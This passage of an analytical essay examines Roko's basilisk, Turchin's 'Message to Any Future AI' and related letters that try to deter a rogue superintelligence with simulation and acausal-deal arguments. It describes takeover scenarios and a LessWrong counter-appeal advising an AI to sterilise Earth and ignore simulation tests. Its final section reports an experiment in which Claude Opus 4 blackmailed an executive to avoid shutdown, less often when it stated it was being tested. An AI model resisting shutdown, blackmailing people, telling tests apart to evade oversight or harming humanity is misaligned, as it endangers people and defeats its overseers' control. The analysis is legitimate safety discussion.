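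Bensinger argues that other users promptly rejected Roko's claims, but that outsiders took the ban as a sign that users believed them, and the ban also kept users from correcting that impression. He notes that Auerbach's article never establishes how many users believed the argument, if any did. RationalWiki's article partly supports him, since its editors say that the comments on the deleted post contained extensive refutations.

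Much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish fearing the argument from believing it. RationalWiki's best evidence is about fear, and its editors acknowledge that people can be badly frightened by an idea they consider silly. The survey asked only about anxiety, and its respondents chose to take part. None of this shows that most users ever accepted the argument. In *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), an outside critic also found it unclear how seriously people had taken it. West Coast Stat Views still wrote of terrorised "True Believers" in July 2026, but relied on quoting other people's retellings.

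### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that even a small chance that God exists justifies living as a Christian, because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. The punishment Roko described is terrible but finite, so its probability matters. Let *p* be the probability that the AI will exist and punish you for holding back, T the harm it would do you, and G the loss to you from giving away all your disposable income. Under the wager, giving is the better choice if *p* × T is greater than G.

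The argument depends on a long chain of assumptions about the AI, its methods and the people it copies. If there were ten independent assumptions, each with a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be less than one in a thousand. Such a low probability does not by itself defeat the wager, because T could be many thousands of times G.

The usual objection to Pascal is that there might be other gods, including one who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Similarly, a different AI might punish people who helped to create Roko's. If the probability of this is *q* and the harm is the same, giving makes sense only when (*p* − *q*) × T is greater than G. Yudkowsky raised the possibility of an opposing AI in the original discussion, and Roko acknowledged this weakness in his argument in 2020. People were trying to build a benevolent AI and nobody was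 trying to build its opposite, but a benevolent AI might as easily disapprove of people who reward blackmail as of people who gave too little.

Roko's basilisk differs from Pascal's wager in that ignoring the AI may remove its only reason to punish you, whereas ignoring God does not make him any less likely to do so.

Beth Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a paper in *Implicit Religion*, considers thought experiments like this one as a form of implicit religion. The philosopher Isabel Millar, whom Felton quotes, compares the basilisk to the God of the Old Testament, who is "nice, but only if you deserve it". These comparisons may help explain why the story spread, but they are irrelevant to whether the threat would work.

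### The resemblance to Nelson's proposal

According to RationalWiki's summary, Roko's post also proposed acausal trade with rogue AIs in other quantum branches. This is closer to Nelson's scheme than the basilisk is, because Nelson also wanted to influence a rogue AI through what a benevolent AI would do in a different possible future. But RationalWiki's account of the background to Roko's post lists two posts by Armstrong and a workshop where Yudkowsky discussed decision theory. It does not mention Nelson there, so on this evidence the link is only a resemblance.

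The same editors suggest turning the threat on the basilisk. It could not prove that it was outside a simulation, and a more powerful AI might be testing whether it would torture people. This closely resembles Nelson's testing simulation, though the editors again don't name him. The basilisk gains little by punishing anyone once it exists, so even a slight suspicion that it is being tested might restrain it. It would still need some reason to expect a tester that objects to torture rather than one that demands it. Nelson's public promise was meant to give a rogue AI such a reason.

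## Alexey Turchin's "Message to Any Future AI"

Turchin wrote "Message to Any Future AI" for a rogue AI to read, to give it reasons for restraint. Turchin, a researcher at the Foundation Science for Life Extension, published version 0.7 in November 2017 as an entry for an AI alignment prize. Version 0.79 followed in September 2021. The message is addressed to a "Young AI", which is already smarter than people and is improving itself but is not yet a superintelligence. He considers this the most dangerous stage, because the AI is under pressure from rival AIs and people can still switch it off. The AI may also have no time to think of good reasons for sparing humanity, so he lists about forty.

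The message is a last defence, for use if people have failed to slow AI down, align it, catch it turning hostile and confine it. Turchin estimates a roughly 1% chance that it would make an unsafe AI safer. It has five parts: advice on how a Young AI can survive, "Easter eggs" (mainly the simulation argument) that make it doubt its world is real, unsolvable problems that might halt it, an acausal deal, and arguments that people are worth more to it alive than as raw material.

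### What Turchin takes from Nelson and what he changes

Turchin calls Nelson's scheme the most explicit earlier proposal for controlling a future AI with a message, and titles one subsection "Rolf Nelson's attack". He thinks the original still works, but he changes it in several ways.

Nelson's benevolent AI makes one copy of one rogue AI, while Turchin's has the resources of a galaxy and makes billions of copies of every plausible design, so that the simulated rogue AIs outnumber the free ones. Suppose there are R free rogue AIs of some design, and there is a probability *g* that a benevolent AI somewhere simulates that design, making N copies. A rogue AI's probability of being a copy is then *g* × N/(N + R). If R is 1,000 and *g* is 1%, this probability is about one in 100,000 with a single copy and almost 1% with a billion. It can't exceed *g* however many copies there are, unless the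 AI also treats the number of copies as evidence that it lives in a world full of them, which is a disputed way of reasoning.

So it matters a great deal whether anyone will run the simulations. Nelson relied on people building a benevolent AI and asking it to keep his promise. Turchin needs only one benevolent AI anywhere in the universe, even if every AI on Earth goes wrong. He also asks any benevolent AI that reads his message to simulate the most likely rogue AIs in very large numbers. But an alien AI will not have read this request, so it would have to think of the plan itself, guess which rogue AIs people on Earth might build, and care what happened to those people.

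Turchin also wants the AI to be unsure how many simulations it is inside. An AI that breaks out of one might find itself in another, where someone is watching. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a similar plan, in which developers train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one and repeat. The supplement rejects the plan because an AI has many ways to work out that it is not in a simulation, and today's AIs can often tell when someone is testing them. That is a serious problem for developers who are less clever than the AI, but it matters less if a galaxy-sized AI is simulating a young one.

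Turchin's threat is harsher than Nelson's, which is to switch off a simulated copy that destroys humanity. Turchin also mentions a "personal hell" of infinite negative utility. He asks more of the rogue AI as well, since it must spare people and use a small part of its resources to behave as a benevolent AI would.

A reader of the 2017 version asked whether the rogue AI could fight back by simulating benevolent AIs. Turchin replied that this would take the energy of a million galaxies, while keeping humanity alive would take about 100 billion tonnes of material. Another reader asked why a testing simulation would contain any hint that it was one, since hints would spoil the test. The paper offers several supposed hints, such as the Sun and Moon appearing to be the same size in the sky. These add little to the argument, because the real AI and its copies would see the same Sun and Moon and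 read the same message. They could, however, learn from the message that someone intends to run the simulations.

### The estimate

Turchin multiplies three probabilities, which he regards as minimum figures:

- The AI is in a simulation: 0.5.
- The simulation is testing the AI's behavior: 0.1.
- The main thing being tested is whether the AI is violent towards its creators: 0.1.

The result is 0.005, or 0.5 percent. Turchin estimates that acting benevolently would use less than one-millionth of the AI's resources. Dividing 0.005 by 0.000001 gives 5,000, so the AI should expect to gain at least 5,000 times what it uses.

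As with Nelson's figures, restraint is the better choice whenever *p*, the probability of being in a testing simulation, exceeds *c*, the cost of restraint. But Turchin's acausal deal requires the AI to spend at least 0.001 of its resources on benevolence, which reduces the ratio of *p* to *c* to 5. The second and third probabilities are also guesses. If each were 0.01, *p* would be 0.00005, which is 50 times the smaller cost but only a twentieth of the larger one.

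How much the AI gives up depends on what it has to preserve. Turchin allows ten tonnes of space station per person, which for all of humanity is less than one part in 100 billion of the solid matter within easy reach. But the Earth makes up about half of that matter, so a Young AI that left the planet alone would give up a hundred times more early building material than a 0.005 chance of punishment can justify. The loss becomes trivial only once the AI has spread to other stars.

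People might also switch the AI off. If sparing them raises that risk by one percentage point, the increase is twice *p*, and killing them is the better choice. Turchin answers that an AI can't safely kill people while it still needs them to run power stations, and has little to fear from them once it doesn't. If he is right, a Young AI has a good reason to spare humanity whether or not it is in a simulation.

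The estimate also assumes that a copy that behaves well will be kept running. If the simulators end the test as soon as they have their answer, the copy loses everything however it behaves, so only simulations that treat good and bad copies differently should count towards *p*.

Finally, the argument requires that no comparable simulation reward the opposite conduct. Let *q* be the probability that the AI is in a simulation where sparing people gets it switched off. Restraint is then better only if *p* − *q* is greater than *c*. Turchin expects self-improving AIs to test their successors in simulations and switch off any that are not benevolent to their creators. But the creator in those tests would be an AI, and a paperclip maximizer might switch off a successor that spent resources on people instead of paperclips. Turchin believes it would want a successor that is kind to all beings, since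 it could not trust any other sort. But it could also just test for loyalty to itself and to paperclips. If *c* is one-millionth, *p* has to exceed *q* by very little, but the estimate includes no figure for *q*.

### What if only the real world counts?

Donald Hobson, who commented on an early draft, objected that a rogue AI might value only what happens in the real world. Such an AI will act as if it is in the real world, no matter how likely it thinks a simulation is. Nelson's promise has the same weakness. Turchin gives several replies.

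One of Turchin's arguments is that alien AIs may be observing the real world and may not trust an AI that turned on its makers. He takes the idea of alien AIs as peers from Bostrom (2014). *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* proposes a fallback plan for programmers who can't work out how to give an AI human values. They would instead make it want other AIs across the universe to produce "cookies", small data files that a superintelligence could make with very few resources. The AI can't make the distant cookies itself, so it has a reason to strike an acausal deal in which alien AIs make them in exchange for some influence over what it does here. Some of those alien AIs may want it to treat people well.

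In Bostrom's example, a paperclip maximizer has 100 billion galaxies, and its payoff would rise by 10% if every alien AI made a cookie. He says it would give up as many as a billion galaxies to get cookies from 1% of the alien AIs. If the aliens capture 1% of that billion, 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and those values carry 1% of the weight in their decisions, humanity gets a thousand galaxies. By his formula, both results should be a tenth as large, because cookies from 1% of the alien AIs would raise the payoff by only 0.1%. Humanity would then get a hundred galaxies, which would still be plenty.

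Bostrom gives the AI this value because an ordinary paperclip maximizer might not be interested in such deals. He acknowledges that it might care only about paperclips it made itself and discount the possibility that it is in a simulation. Bostrom, whose paper Turchin uses against Hobson, therefore accepts that an AI like Hobson's is possible. Alien observers might still deter it, but only if they exist, find out what happened on Earth and object to it.

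Turchin also suggests that the world might be a simulation with no host, produced by the laws of nature alone. Simulations would then be the only reality, and an AI that ignored them would have nothing left to value. But there would also be nobody running the simulation to test the AI.

His reply about tests before release is much better. If developers test an AI in a simulation and it attacks people, they won't release it, and it will never make any real paperclips. Its conduct in the simulation then affects the real world, which is all that Hobson's AI cares about. This reply doesn't help Nelson's version of the threat, which never offers to release a well-behaved copy. The deterrent also stops working once the AI sees something its testers could not have faked. Human developers could hardly build the kind of simulation Turchin suggests, which could make an AI believe it was already the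 size of a galaxy.

### Pascal's wager and imaginary masters

Turchin admits that most of his arguments resemble Pascal's wager, and an AI might protect itself from extravagant threats by ignoring all small probabilities. He replies that its chance of being in a simulation is probably above 0.5 and may be above 0.99. His argument depends on the chance that it is in a *testing* simulation, which he puts at 0.005, but even that is large enough to matter when restraint requires so little sacrifice. His claim that he could give any AI infinite utility if it is benevolent is weaker, because anyone who wanted humanity dead could promise the same reward for killing everyone.

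Another objection is that remote possibilities cancel out, since there might also be some unlikely reason to kill everyone. Turchin answers that an AI that waits can still kill people later, while one that kills them can't easily undo it. This is a good argument for waiting if the AI loses little by it. He also relies on the number of his arguments. If forty independent arguments each had a 0.1% chance of being right, there would be a nearly 4% chance that at least one was. But many of them assume that some powerful observer cares about humans, so those would all fail if none does.

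The message could also backfire, as Turchin himself acknowledges, because an AI that decides it is in a simulation may stop serving its real makers and try to please whoever it imagines is running the simulation. A paperclip maximizer has no loyalty to people to lose, and Turchin tells any AI that knows it is benevolent to ignore the message. This does not help if an AI is unsure of its own goals. Turchin hopes that an AI that cannot tell who is watching will be kind to everyone, but it might just as easily imagine a simulator with very different preferences.

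An AI would also need a reason to trust Turchin. He worries that hackers could use messages like his to control AIs, so he tries to claim the role of messenger first. He declares that at least one of several statements is true, among them that he is a messenger from the simulation's owners and that all future "simulation prophets" are phony. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that someone so eager to survive would argue for sparing humanity whether or not it was in the AI's interest. Turchin replied that an offer does not depend on the motive behind it. When the reader said that he might not be sincere about his offers either, Turchin cited the precommitment he had taken from Nelson, which gives the AI information about the outside world that it could not work out alone. But people who want to survive have a reason to announce such a precommitment even if they don't intend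 to keep it.

### The AI Elf

Turchin thinks Roko's basilisk fails because distant punishments do little to motivate people. He also notices that the basilisk places an obligation on the AI, since nobody has a reason to fear a punishment that the AI won't carry out. His "AI Elf" reverses the threat: the AI is benevolent to people in return for being created, whatever its final goal. It has a reason to be grateful because almost any goal is more likely to be achieved if an AI with that goal exists.

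Turchin first considers giving people who help a larger payment than those who don't, for example $2 million each instead of $1 million. A small difference would motivate nobody, and a large one would in effect punish everyone else, as in Roko's basilisk. He therefore chooses benevolence towards everyone as the reward. This is fairer, but it gives individuals no selfish reason to help, because they get the reward anyway.

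The AI receives its benefit, existence, before it has to do anything in return, like Parfit's hitchhiker, who has to pay for his ride only after he is safe in town. Turchin names aliens, the AI's own successors and the owners of any simulation as witnesses who will judge whether it keeps its word. He also considers the objection that somebody else would have built an AI anyway. He replies that this other AI would have had different goals, so each AI still owes its existence to its own makers. But an AI has a reason to keep the bargain only if its makers would not have built an AI that they expected to break it. People who create a paperclip maximizer by accident expected to build something else, so their decision did not depend on whether a paperclip maximizer would keep the bargain.

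The human side of the deal is also awkward. Turchin promises that people will build superintelligent AI "as soon as possible", before some other catastrophe kills them, but his first line of defence against rogue AI is to prevent or delay its creation.

### Miller's appeal and the reply to it

In 2023 James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller published "An Appeal to AI Superintelligence: Reasons to Preserve Humanity" on LessWrong, citing both Nelson and Turchin. Their letter is shorter and more polite than Turchin's but includes many of the same arguments, including that the AI may be in a test of its intentions. They add that humans may create vast numbers of simulations of the years when AI arrived, if they survive and keep playing video games about important periods of history. They promise to be kind to any simulated superintelligence in their power that treats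 humanity with respect.

One commenter worried that such appeals reduce the risk of extinction but increase the risk of suffering, because few of the arguments give an AI any reason to make people's lives worth living. Another, writing as the AI, said it would keep some humans only while it was unsure whether they were useful. Turchin himself calculates that a small group of people would need only a space base of several thousand tonnes, so an AI that wanted humans for study or trade could keep a few and dispose of the rest. He says that torturing them would ruin their value in a trade with aliens, but the AI could still keep them in misery without torturing them.

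A counter-appeal on LessWrong addresses the AI directly and recommends more or less this outcome. Its author advises the AI to sterilise the Earth and keep a few thousand people in a space habitat, where it can cut off life support if they cause trouble. The author calls the simulation argument "religion, targeted at AI" and recommends ignoring it, since an AI that gives in to it will never be free. The author also reverses the argument, suggesting that AIs may be running the simulation to see whether people enslave AIs. Turchin's estimate leaves out opposing simulations of this kind.

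Chakrabarti (2025) revised Miller's letter and kept the simulation argument, again citing Nelson and Turchin. The new version asks the AI not to "Replace" humanity, which it defines to include enslaving people or making them suffer materially more than they do now, so it asks for decent conditions as well as survival. Whether the AI has any reason to agree still depends on what the imagined testers, aliens or trading partners want.

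### Can a text change what an AI does?

All these letters depend on an AI reading them, most likely in its training data. When a reader asked ChatGPT about Turchin's article, it described a guide to being kind to future intelligent beings. Recent experiments support two of the premises behind such letters. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about how AIs behave. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs cut the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about misbehaving AIs increased misaligned behavior. Further training weakened these effects but did not remove them. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email, where it found that an executive planned to shut it down and was having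 an affair. The researchers asked the model to consider whether the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. Suspecting a test may therefore restrain a model, but this helps little once the model concludes that nobody is testing it. Neither experiment used a message like Turchin's or involved the kind of AI he is writing to.
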